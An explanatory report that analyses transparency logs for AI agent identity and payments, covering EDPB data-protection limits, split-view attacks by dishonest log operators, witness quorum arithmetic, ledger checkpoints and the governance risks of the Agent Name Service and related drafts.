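The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) advises against putting personal data on a blockchain, even if it is encrypted or hashed. Encrypted personal data is still personal data, and the EDPB warns that advances in technology will eventually make even the best encryption insecure if the chain lasts indefinitely. A salted hash is also personal data, and an unsalted hash generally doesn't give enough protection on a public chain.

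This is a serious problem for Sello when an individual owns the agent, because Sello publishes encrypted accounts in a permanent log. The token hash is probably personal data too, since the services that hold the token may be able to link it to a person.

The usual remedy is to keep the data off the log. For a rejected job applicant, the software company could store the decision and a long salt in an ordinary database and log only the salted hash. If the applicant asked for erasure, the company would delete the decision and the salt. The hash would stay in the log, so other entries' proofs would still work, but nobody could connect the hash to the applicant. The EDPB prefers a related cryptographic method that reveals nothing about the original once its owner has deleted the supporting data.

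Deletion also destroys evidence. A software company could delete an awkward record and say it was protecting someone's privacy. Other laws limit this in some cases. The EDPB points out that EU money-laundering rules require the businesses they cover to keep identity and transaction data for at least five years after a customer relationship ends. The AI Act's minimum for hiring logs is only six months. It would be better to give the applicant a copy of the decision and its salt when the decision is made, so that the company couldn't destroy the only evidence.

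Mistakes are easier to deal with, because the EDPB accepts that a later entry cancelling the wrong one is sometimes enough.

Identity entries are the hardest case because domain owners need to read them. The EDPB allows public blockchains only when public access is necessary for at least one purpose of the processing. Letting strangers check names in a registry is a good reason to publish a sole trader's entry while the agent is in use, but a weaker reason to keep it twenty years after the agent is gone. A log operator could start a new log each year and delete each old log in full when its retention period ends. Monitors would still have their own copies, and the EDPB expects whoever is responsible for the data to be able to delete those too.

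## How a log could be stopped from showing different people different records

A monitor can check only the entries that the log operator shows it. If the operator shows someone else a different version, the monitor will find nothing wrong.

Suppose a thief steals the private key of the sawmill's agent. The sawmill revokes the agent's registration the same morning, but the thief has bribed one of the log operator's employees who can sign checkpoints. In this small example, the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today, and the sawmill's registration is entry 3.

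| Entry | Shown to the furniture maker's agent | Shown to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Same entries | Same entries |
| 8 | Registration of an unrelated agent | Revocation of the sawmill's registration |

The thief sends the furniture maker's agent an invoice for $9,000, signed with the stolen key. The agent requests an inclusion proof for entry 3 and a consistency proof from yesterday's checkpoint from the log, and the operator builds both from the false tree. The first six entries are the same in both trees, so the agent can rebuild yesterday's root from the consistency proof, and both proofs match the signed root of the false tree. Everyone else gets equally valid proofs for the true tree. The sorted tree of revocations described earlier wouldn't help, because the operator can build one for each version.

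The operator now has to show the furniture maker the false version permanently, because no consistency proof can connect that version to the true one. That is hard with a monitor that comes back every day. But an agent may check the log once, pay a second later and shut down without saving the checkpoint. The furniture maker's next agent then has no earlier checkpoint to compare, so the operator can safely show it the true log.

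Agents can also make it easier for a log's operator to choose whom to deceive. Unlike a browser checking a certificate, a client that follows the April draft of the Agent Name Service (ANS) by Courtney and colleagues may have to ask the log for a registration receipt. The operator can then see which network address is asking about the sawmill and give a false answer only to that address.

### Comparing checkpoints and using several logs

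Clients could catch the operator by comparing checkpoints, but most checkpoints will cover different numbers of entries. If the furniture maker's checkpoint covers eight entries and another customer's covers eleven, they need a consistency proof between the two. An operator that has shown them different records can't produce one, but it can blame an outage. The missing proof is suspicious, but it doesn't establish that the operator cheated.

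This defence works only if both clients saved their checkpoints, they saw different versions of the log, and the attacker can't block their messages to each other. It also comes too late to protect an agent that has already paid.

Using several logs works only if at least one operator is honest. CT's requirement of two operators suits certificates, but a revocation needs a different rule. The sawmill would submit the revocation to two logs, and the furniture maker's agent would have to check both and refuse to pay if either contained it. If the agent could pay after finding no revocation in just one log, the thief could succeed by bribing either operator. However, requiring both checks means that an outage at either log would delay the payment. ANS records each registration in a single log.

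### How many witnesses have to sign

Witnesses make the comparison before the client acts. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness countersigns a checkpoint only after verifying that it is consistent with those the witness signed before. The witness doesn't judge the entries. An honest witness that had signed the true eight-entry checkpoint would refuse to sign the false one. Sigsum, a transparency log project, uses a form of witnessing and describes it as a gossip protocol built directly into the log.

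Say there are n witnesses, and clients accept a checkpoint only if at least k of them have signed it. To fool the furniture maker's agent and satisfy everyone else, the operator needs k signatures on each of two conflicting checkpoints, or 2k in total. If every witness signed only one of them, there would be at most n signatures. At least 2k − n witnesses must therefore have signed both. Honest witnesses never do that, so the attack fails if the number of dishonest witnesses, f, is smaller than this overlap:

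```
2k - n > f
```

With nine witnesses and six required signatures, any two sets of six signers share at least 2 × 6 − 9 = 3 witnesses, so two dishonest witnesses can't carry out the attack. Three could do it by signing both checkpoints while the operator shows each checkpoint to a different three of the six honest witnesses. Each checkpoint would then have six signatures.

Clients can still get six signatures when three witnesses are offline. But a dishonest witness can also refuse to sign. If two refuse and more than one honest witness is offline, the log can't produce checkpoints that clients will accept.

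| Signatures required from nine witnesses | Witnesses that must sign both versions | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Witnesses that may be absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 fewer than 4, or 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

In a message to Sigsum's mailing list, Möller (2023) gives seven signatures as the minimum for a log with nine witnesses. Möller wants the log to tolerate the same number of bad witnesses whether they refuse to sign or sign both versions. Requiring only six signatures would let the log tolerate three witnesses who refuse, but not three who sign both. Six is still enough if the log's operator expects at most two dishonest witnesses and wants to allow for an extra outage.

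The formula assumes that everyone relies on the same nine witnesses. If the furniture maker's agent trusts one group of witnesses and the sawmill's monitor trusts another with no members in common, the operator can show each group a different tree without corrupting any witness.

The witnesses also have to be independent. transparency.dev reports that custodians are running 15 devices called ArmoredWitness. If clients required 11 signatures, the formula would allow for six dishonest devices. But a single team, TrustFabric, operates the network, and transparency.dev counts it as one "reputational unit". A malicious update from that team could corrupt all 15 devices at once. The devices' software has its own transparency log, so outsiders would have a chance of finding the update.

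Finally, a checkpoint with many signatures may still be old. The operator could give the furniture maker's agent a genuine checkpoint from before the revocation, signed by all nine witnesses. The agent therefore also needs to reject checkpoints older than a set limit, such as the ten minutes suggested earlier for revoked grants.

### Checkpoints on a public ledger

A log operator can publish its checkpoints on a ledger that many computers maintain, instead of asking witnesses to sign them. Everyone who reads the ledger should then see the same checkpoints. For example, *rekor-evm* records checkpoints from Sigstore's Rekor log on networks connected to Ethereum. A client still has to get a starting Ethereum checkpoint from a source it trusts.

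ANS relies on a ledger, while AGTP (the proposed protocol for agents' traffic) and *The Agent Record* rely on witnesses. None of the three requires every client to check the evidence from the ledger or witnesses before acting.

| | ANS, April draft | AGTP | *The Agent Record* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Checkpoints on Hedera, a public ledger | Witness signatures | Witness signatures |
| Required? | No | No | Only for the best of four verdicts |
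| Who are the witnesses? | None; the ledger orders the checkpoints | Parties invited by the platform | Parties independent of the registry, whose keys the client has chosen to trust |
| Does the client check before acting? | Not at any of the three levels | Only if it chooses to | The software reports a verdict, and the client decides what to do |

Snitker, in *HCS-27 Standard*, defines the ledger format that ANS uses. The log operator posts each checkpoint to a topic, a numbered channel on Hedera, which gives every message a place in a fixed order and a time. Leaving out the technical fields, a message looks like this:

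```
log size         1,040
root hash        fT7q...
previous size    1,000
previous root    n19c...
```

The previous size and root must match the last accepted message, but that doesn't prove that the log has only grown, because the consistency proofs stay off the ledger. An operator could post the root of a false tree, then post the root of a larger true tree and name the false one as its predecessor. The messages would link correctly, and only someone who asked for a consistency proof would discover the fraud, whereas an honest witness would have asked for that proof before signing.

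Snitker also warns that an operator could publish conflicting streams of checkpoints, and tells auditors to settle on one topic for each log. Clients would need to learn the topic's number from someone other than the operator. Hashgraph Online's *HCS-27* describes software that reads the messages from mirror nodes, servers that keep copies of the ledger's history. A client that reads from only one mirror node has to trust that node not to omit messages.

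### What can happen between two ledger checkpoints

Courtney and colleagues argue that the log operator "cannot backdate an event" because the ledger supplies an independent timestamp. Suppose the operator posts a checkpoint to the ledger every five minutes, the interval Snitker gives as an example. The log has 1,000 entries at noon and 1,040 at 12:05. At 12:04 the operator adds a false registration and backdates it to 5 March. Anyone who checks the entry's position against the noon checkpoint can see that it wasn't among the first 1,000, so the operator must have added it after noon.

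The claim is right to that extent, but if the operator dated the entry 12:01, nothing on the ledger would contradict it. The ledger shows only that the entry was added between two posts. The operator chooses how often to post, and Snitker allows it to post less often than the log signs checkpoints. With one post a day, the operator could backdate an entry by almost 24 hours.

The operator can also use the interval to show someone a false tree that it never posts to the ledger. Suppose the sawmill revokes its registration at 12:01. At 12:02 the operator shows the furniture maker's agent a signed checkpoint for a tree without the revocation, and the agent pays the thief. At 12:05 the operator posts the root of the true tree, which contains the revocation. An auditor who checked every message on the ledger and every consistency proof between them would find nothing wrong.

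If the furniture maker's agent had saved the 12:02 checkpoint, the furniture maker could expose the operator, because the operator couldn't prove that checkpoint consistent with the one posted at 12:05. Better still, the agent could wait for the 12:05 post and check its proofs against that root before paying.

The April draft requires neither precaution. Even at Gold, the strictest level, the client verifies the log's signature and inclusion proof without reading the ledger. In the draft's sample response from a log, the client receives the agent's status, its logged registration, an inclusion proof and a signed root, but no ledger timestamp or topic number. How often the operator posts to the ledger therefore makes no difference to this client. Courtney and colleagues' statement that the other components can detect the compromise of any single one is too strong, since none of them receives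 the false tree.

A dishonest operator may not need a false tree to hide a revocation. The inclusion proof for a revoked registration stays valid, as it does for a revoked grant. The status "ACTIVE" is the operator's own statement, so the operator could keep sending it. The draft's most thorough procedure compares the status with the agent's latest log entry, but the client gets that entry from the same operator.

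GoDaddy's *ANS Registry Go SDK* follows the same pattern. It can retrieve the log's past checkpoints, but it gets them from the log itself, and its feature list includes no ledger or witness check. Snitker calls ledger verification an "optional enhancement" for software that looks up agents. The specifications are still drafts, so the Agent Name Service project could require the check at Gold.

### Witnesses in AGTP and The Agent Record

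In AGTP, a platform may ask a witness to countersign its log's checkpoints, and a client may require that signature. But Hood leaves to a later version how to choose witnesses, how clients learn the witnesses' keys, and how to format a countersigned checkpoint. Until then, companies that follow the draft have no common way to use witnesses. A platform that chooses its own witnesses could also choose ones that are friendly to it.

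The client must verify the inclusion proof for the agent's origin document and the platform's signature on the checkpoint. The furniture maker's agent would pass both checks in the attack described above. The client also isn't required to search for revocations. Hood recognises that a platform could run two parallel logs and expects monitors to notice the conflicting checkpoints. But a monitor that gets its checkpoints from the platform may see only one version, and Hood postpones the rules for monitors too.

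*The Agent Record*, a draft submitted to the IETF, has the most developed rules. In its working registry, witnesses check the log every five minutes. They publish their signatures somewhere the registry can't write to. The verification software must return one of four verdicts:

- "witnessed" if the proofs are valid and a witness the client already trusts has signed the checkpoint
- "consistent-unwitnessed" if the client has only the registry's key from an independent source
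- "unanchored" if every key came from the file under examination
- "diverged" if a proof fails, a key is wrong, a witness refused the checkpoint, or a witnessed checkpoint conflicts with the registry's

A witness's first signature doesn't count towards "witnessed". If a witness loses its saved checkpoints, or the registry renames its log, the witness has nothing to compare a new checkpoint with and could sign a rewritten history. The draft also makes a more limited claim about backdating than ANS does, which is that witnessed checkpoints fix an entry's time only to within one interval.

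The weak point is the number of witnesses. One trusted signature is enough for the best verdict, so k is 1. With two witnesses, 2k − n is zero, so a registry can split its log without any dishonest witness by showing one tree to the furniture maker and witness 1, and another to the sawmill and witness 2. Each witness would see a log that only grew. Somebody could still find the conflict by comparing the published signatures, but the furniture maker's agent might already have paid.

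The draft also shows how easily verification software can go wrong. Two outside reviewers each found a case in which the original verifier took a key from the file it was checking. A forger could have invented a history, signed it with a new key and put that key in the file. The developers then found that the verifier accepted forged proofs for logs with more than about 4.3 billion entries, because some programming languages cut large numbers down to 32 bits in one of the steps. They fixed these faults, but as of August 2026 no independent developer had rebuilt the verifier from the draft.

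All three designs could protect the furniture maker's agent better if the sawmill's agent had to send evidence with each invoice. That evidence would be a checkpoint less than ten minutes old with six of nine witness signatures, an inclusion proof for the registration, and a proof from the sorted tree that nobody had revoked it. The witnesses would also have to check that the sorted tree matched the log, which ordinary witnesses don't do. The furniture maker's agent could then verify the evidence without contacting the log operator, as long as its software had a built-in list of the nine witnesses.

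## Who would run the logs, and how they could be captured

A log is captured when a party whose interests conflict with the log's purpose controls the log or its rules. For example, an operator could refuse to register its competitors. Nine honest witnesses can stop an operator from showing different histories to different people, but they would still countersign every checkpoint of this log, because a log with missing entries still grows consistently.

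### What a captured operator could do

Suppose the company that registers agents also sells an order-taking agent for sawmills, and the sawmill has chosen a competitor's.

| What the company does | Example | What cryptography can show |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses an entry | It never answers the sawmill's application | Nothing, unless it had signed a promise to log the entry |
| Delays an entry | It registers its own customers in a minute and the sawmill in a month | A missed deadline, if it had signed a promise with a date |
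| Favours its customers | It checks their applications less strictly | Nothing |
| Sells access or rankings | It shows subscribers new entries an hour early | Nothing |
| Shapes the rules | It gives higher scores to agents that use a product it sells | Nothing, though anyone can read published rules |
| Bends to a government | It revokes registrations from one country | The revocations, but not the order behind them |
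| Closes down | It switches off the server | Old entries still pass if someone kept copies |

Certificate Transparency (CT) deals with part of the first two problems. If a log signs a timestamp for a certificate and then leaves the certificate out, the signed timestamp is evidence of the omission, but if the log never replies to a submission, there is no signature to use as evidence.

The April draft of the Agent Name Service (ANS) gives an applicant less than that, because an application leaves no public trace until the registration authority sends it to the log. Courtney and colleagues set a target of under two minutes for the median time to activate a registration, but an authority could meet that target while keeping nearly half its applicants waiting for a month. The draft's sample log entry doesn't include the time of the application, so nobody could calculate the delay from the log.

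### Six kinds of operator

| Operator | Reason to run a log | Likely funding | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | Demand for names, certificates and hosting | Fees or domain sales | An impostor's domain is also a sale |
| AI laboratory | Customers may trust its agents more | Revenue from models | The log may record its own agents' mistakes |
| Cloud or payment firm | Less fraud, more business | Its main business | It may be a party to disputes, and it competes with companies in the log |
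| Nonprofit foundation | Its mission | Members and donors | Its members may be the companies in the log |
| State | Law enforcement and consumer protection | Taxes or regulated fees | Political pressure |
| Blockchain validators | Transaction fees | Transaction fees | They can sell priority or early access |

An AI laboratory would be a poor choice to run a log of agents' actions, because the log could hold evidence of its own agents' mistakes, such as sending a sawmill $12,000 instead of $1,200. Rival laboratories might also hesitate to send it their customers' records. The conflict of interest is milder for a log of identities, since an entry that names an agent rarely embarrasses anyone.

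Cloud and payment firms have the money and staff to keep a large log running. They are the most likely operators of a log of receipts, which would be by far the largest kind of log. But a payment service may itself have caused the error that a receipt is supposed to reveal.

Nonprofits have a good record in CT, where Let's Encrypt runs logs, but they need funding. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which is also part of the Linux Foundation, announced in October that it had passed 300 members, with new ones including Ant Group, MongoDB and Royal Bank of Canada. With that many members, no single one is likely to control the budget, but that doesn't help much if most of them want the same thing, such as light rules for companies that deploy agents.

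A state can keep paying for a log that makes no money, and can replace a private operator it hired. On 1 October 2026, for example, a US government agency announced that Identity Digital would take over the .us internet domain from GoDaddy's registry business, according to Domain Brief's *Identity Digital übernimmt .us, alle Registrare müssen sich neu akkreditieren*. The government pays nothing, but it owns the registration data and must approve the operator's fees. The contract runs for three years, with four optional one-year extensions that give the operator a reason to behave well.

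The same contract requires every company that sells .us names to be American, have an American subsidiary or hold a licence to do business in the United States. That is reasonable for a country's own domain, but a similar rule for a worldwide log of agents would give one government a say over which foreign companies could take part.

If blockchain validators ran the log, no single operator would have to agree to an entry, as long as enough validators were independent. But validators decide the order of entries, and on Ethereum they already take payment for favorable positions from sandwich bots, which trade just before and after someone else's transaction. This would be a problem for a commitment log that ranks promises by order of arrival, because an agent could pay to have its promise placed ahead of an earlier one.

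### The Agent Name Service after GoDaddy

ANS originated at GoDaddy, which describes itself as the world's largest domain registrar. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it would take on the project, and the supporters it quoted stressed neutrality. Wei Chen of Infoblox, which sells DNS services, promised "no gatekeeper". Ken Huang, who co-wrote the ANS drafts, said the foundation's model would ensure that no single actor could compromise the system.

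GoDaddy employees hold three of the five initial seats on the technical steering committee, which decides the rules, according to Rudra (2026) in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. Huang holds the fourth seat, and the fifth belongs to Michael Kantor, head of Hashgraph Online, which publishes the ledger format that ANS uses for its checkpoints. All five members therefore come from organisations that helped to build ANS or supply a part of it.

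The first election must take place within twelve months. After that, no company may hold half or more of the seats, which limits GoDaddy to two out of five. But the cap applies to each company separately. GoDaddy, Cloudflare, DigiCert and Infoblox all back ANS and sell domain names, certificates or DNS services, and together they could fill the committee without breaking the rule. The charter calls for open meetings and visible decisions, so outsiders could at least see this happen.

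Moving the specification to a foundation also doesn't change who runs the servers. According to the March 2026 version of GoDaddy's developer documentation for the working service, registrations go to GoDaddy's own address and require a key from GoDaddy. Registration ends with an entry in a log, which GoDaddy probably runs too, though the documentation doesn't name the operator. A company that lost its GoDaddy account might therefore be unable to register an agent with the service.

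If the sawmill's domain is with GoDaddy, the service checks the domain and publishes the DNS records automatically. A sawmill with another registrar has to publish the records itself, because GoDaddy can't edit records held elsewhere. Even so, the difference gives customers a reason to keep their domain, DNS and agent registration with one company.

### An industry that would like to sell the names

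Alan Wallace, a communications consultant, made the commercial objection in a CircleID article on 10 November 2026. The headline was that every agent needs a name and "the Domain Industry Would Like to Sell It". Wallace compares two proposals, ANS and Identity Digital's DNSid, which both began at companies that earn money from domain names.

Chen answers that organisations can use domains they already own. This works well for the sawmill, which can create orders.sawmill.example without buying anything, but less well for an individual with no domain. The draft leaves the fee model to a future paper, so it's also unclear whether ANS registration itself will cost money.

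The industry can earn money from certificates as well as names. In the April draft, an agent gets a higher identity score if its website has a certificate that a CA issues only after checking the organisation behind the site. GoDaddy and DigiCert both sell these certificates, which Courtney and colleagues concede agents rarely use. The rule is sensible, because checking the organisation would expose the look-alike supplier described earlier, but it would also create a market for an expensive product.

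The more serious conflict is over how strictly to check identities. A registrar earns the same fee from a look-alike domain as from the real one, and each extra check drives away some paying customers. ANS has loosened its requirements since April by making identity certificates optional and postponing company codes. Nothing shows that sales were the reason, and trying to make a new standard easy to adopt would lead to the same changes.

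Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, argues in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, published in Fortune, that without an open standard each large platform will run its own identity system, and its agents will work best with its preferred merchants and payment providers. This is the strongest argument for ANS, because a domain owner who is unhappy with GoDaddy can move the domain to another registrar, while a seller removed from a platform's private registry cannot take its identity elsewhere.

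Sine overstates what the technology can do, however. According to the article, ANS lets a business verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version, while the April draft claims only to prove which version the operator declared. Sine also imagines a supplier that buys a purchasing agent, keeps its software and domain, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. In the draft, monitors watch the public record of who holds the domain, so they might notice a transfer. But if the supplier bought the whole company that owned the domain, the holder would stay the same and the monitors would see no change.

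In slides for a domain-industry summit, GoDaddy (2026) described ANS as "subject to existing governance" by ICANN, which coordinates domain names, the IETF, and the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for website certificates. These bodies govern the parts that ANS borrows, but its new parts, where capture would matter most, have the least outside supervision. ICANN doesn't supervise agent logs, the ANS drafts have no formal standing at the IETF, and the forum's rules don't cover the identity certificates, which come from a private certificate authority.

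### One company as both registration authority and log operator

Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that one entity may run both the registration authority and the log, which would let it "forge events with no independent check". They name checkpoints on a public ledger as the main remedy.

Suppose one company runs both the authority and the log, and a thief bribes an employee there. The employee registers version 1.0.1 of the sawmill's agent with the thief's certificate in the entry. The log accepts the entry because the authority's signature is valid, and five minutes later the company posts the log's new root to the ledger. The ledger proves that the false entry existed by that time. This wouldn't stop the fraud, but it would stop the company from quietly deleting the evidence later.

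A client that checks at the Gold level would also compare the website's certificate with the fingerprint in the sawmill's DNS, so the thief would have to get past that check too. The draft tries to stop an insider from helping the thief by forbidding the authority from writing those fingerprints. But if the same company also hosts the sawmill's DNS, some of its other employees can write them, and only an internal rule separates the two roles. Whoever controls the DNS can also get a new website certificate. The website certificate, DNS fingerprint and log entry, which are supposed to be independent checks, would then all depend on one company.

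The draft acknowledges that its promise to detect the compromise of any single component "does not hold against collusion between the RA and TL operators", who run the authority and the log. A company that runs both could evade detection without colluding with anyone.

The draft's second remedy is to have one company register an agent and another log it. This wouldn't keep the false entry out either, because the log checks the authority's signature and doesn't repeat the domain check. But it would make the entry hard to hide, because an honest log operator would show it to everyone, including the sawmill. The thief would then escape the sawmill's notice only if the sawmill didn't check the log. The remedy depends on having several authorities, which the draft leaves to future work, and elsewhere the draft describes each authority sending its entries to "its own" log.

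Other companies also need working software before they can compete with GoDaddy's service. According to CircleID, the Cloud Security Alliance found mock cryptography in the ANS reference code in June. Mock cryptography lets developers try out a system, but it would provide no security in a real log.

It isn't clear whether the project has fixed this. According to ecosyste.ms, GoDaddy created a public repository on 6 May for a version written in the Go programming language, with a registry, a log and an offline verifier. The Agent Name Service project now offers a reference implementation with the same parts. The Alliance may have reviewed that code or older code. A prospective operator could run a first test in a few minutes by changing one character in a registration receipt and seeing whether the verifier still accepts it.

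### Remedies and the evidence from Certificate Transparency

CT allows CAs to log the certificates they issue, as DigiCert and Let's Encrypt do. Chrome requires timestamps from at least two log operators, so a CA with its own log still needs a timestamp from another operator. ANS could similarly count a registration only if it is in at least one log that the registering authority doesn't run. The .us contract goes further and bars the operator of the .us domain from selling names itself, apart from a temporary exception during the handover. Affiliated companies may sell them if their operations, data and management are strictly separate. According to Domain Brief, an earlier draft of the tender was stricter and would have excluded bidders that owned a registrar.

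Having several operators is the remedy CT supports best. If one log refuses a certificate, the CA can use another. This works for identities and authority grants, but not for promises against a shared budget, which need a single log. Refusal by a commitment log would therefore do the most harm, because competition between operators helps least there.

Open mirrors, complete copies that other people keep, protect against a log's closure. SSLMate already keeps the contents of every CT log. An ANS log would be far easier to copy, because at 24,000 registrations a day and a kilobyte each, it would grow by less than nine gigabytes a year. A mirror should also keep the witnesses' signatures, because otherwise nobody could tell a genuine copy from an edited one after the original had gone. Mirrors can't show applications that the operator refused.

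Published admission rules help with those. The American offices that record secured loans already work under such rules, and CT logs publish which CAs they accept. An agent log could also answer every application within an hour, with a signed promise to log it or a signed refusal citing the rule it applied. The sawmill would still find it hard to prove that the log never answered, but it could ask a witness to submit the application on its behalf and record that no answer came.

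Portable records matter more for agents than for certificates. CT offers little experience of moving a long history, because a website that leaves one CA gets a new certificate from another and the old one soon expires. In the April draft, the sawmill's agent name belongs to its domain and would stay the same if the sawmill moved to a different authority, but the agent's ID and the provider number are valid only at the authority that issued them. The postponed company code was meant to connect records across authorities. Without it, a sawmill with ten years of honest registrations could look like a newcomer after changing authorities, which would discourage it from leaving a bad one.

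The handover of the .us domain is a better precedent. GoDaddy's successor has up to nine months to take over the domain's more than 2.4 million registrations, which is possible because the government owns the data. The rules for an agent log could similarly require an operator that closed or misbehaved to hand over its records in a standard format.

Operators of CT logs mostly pay for them out of other income, so they don't depend on the CAs whose certificates they record. But they can leave when they like, as Let's Encrypt did when it set a date for closing its older logs. A fee for each entry would give operators a reason to stay, but also a reason to accept doubtful entries. An identity log is cheap enough for a foundation or a group of banks to fund without charging per entry. A log of every receipt would cost too much for that, so its operator would probably need either fees or another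 business that benefits from the data.

### Who could expel a bad log

In Certificate Transparency (CT), browser makers expel a log by removing it from their lists of trusted logs. Most of the other remedies depend on this power to expel, because without it an operator could ignore published rules without consequence.

In the April draft of ANS, the software includes a component that decides which authorities to trust. While there is only one authority, the component installs that authority's root certificate. Once there are several, it will download a list of all "compliant" authorities from a "Federation Registry". Whoever runs that registry will be able to remove an authority from every client that uses the list. The draft doesn't name an operator for the registry.

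Courtney and colleagues expect a standards body like the CA/Browser Forum to govern the authorities. But that forum only writes rules, and browser makers decide separately whether to stop trusting a certificate authority that breaks them. An agent system with a similar forum but no equivalent of the browser makers would have no one to enforce its rules.

The steering committee could keep the list of acceptable logs, but this would create a conflict of interest while three of its five members worked for the company with the most to lose. AI laboratories could keep their own lists instead. A laboratory whose agents make millions of purchases could ship them with a list and remove logs from it, as Chrome does. The laboratory would then have much the same power as Google, and could remove a log that had published something embarrassing about its agents. Banks, which have more money at stake,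 could also refuse payments that relied on a log they distrusted.

Two or three independent lists of accepted logs would be safer than one, because no single company could expel a log on its own. Conflicts between lists cause trouble, as when Chrome's and Apple's differed on two DigiCert logs, but the added protection is worth it.

Expelling a log also requires an alternative to it. Chrome can drop a log because other logs are available to record the certificates. If GoDaddy's service were still the only large one when it misbehaved, removing it would cut off every agent registered there, including the honest ones, so a bank or a laboratory would probably tolerate a lot of misbehavior before removing it.
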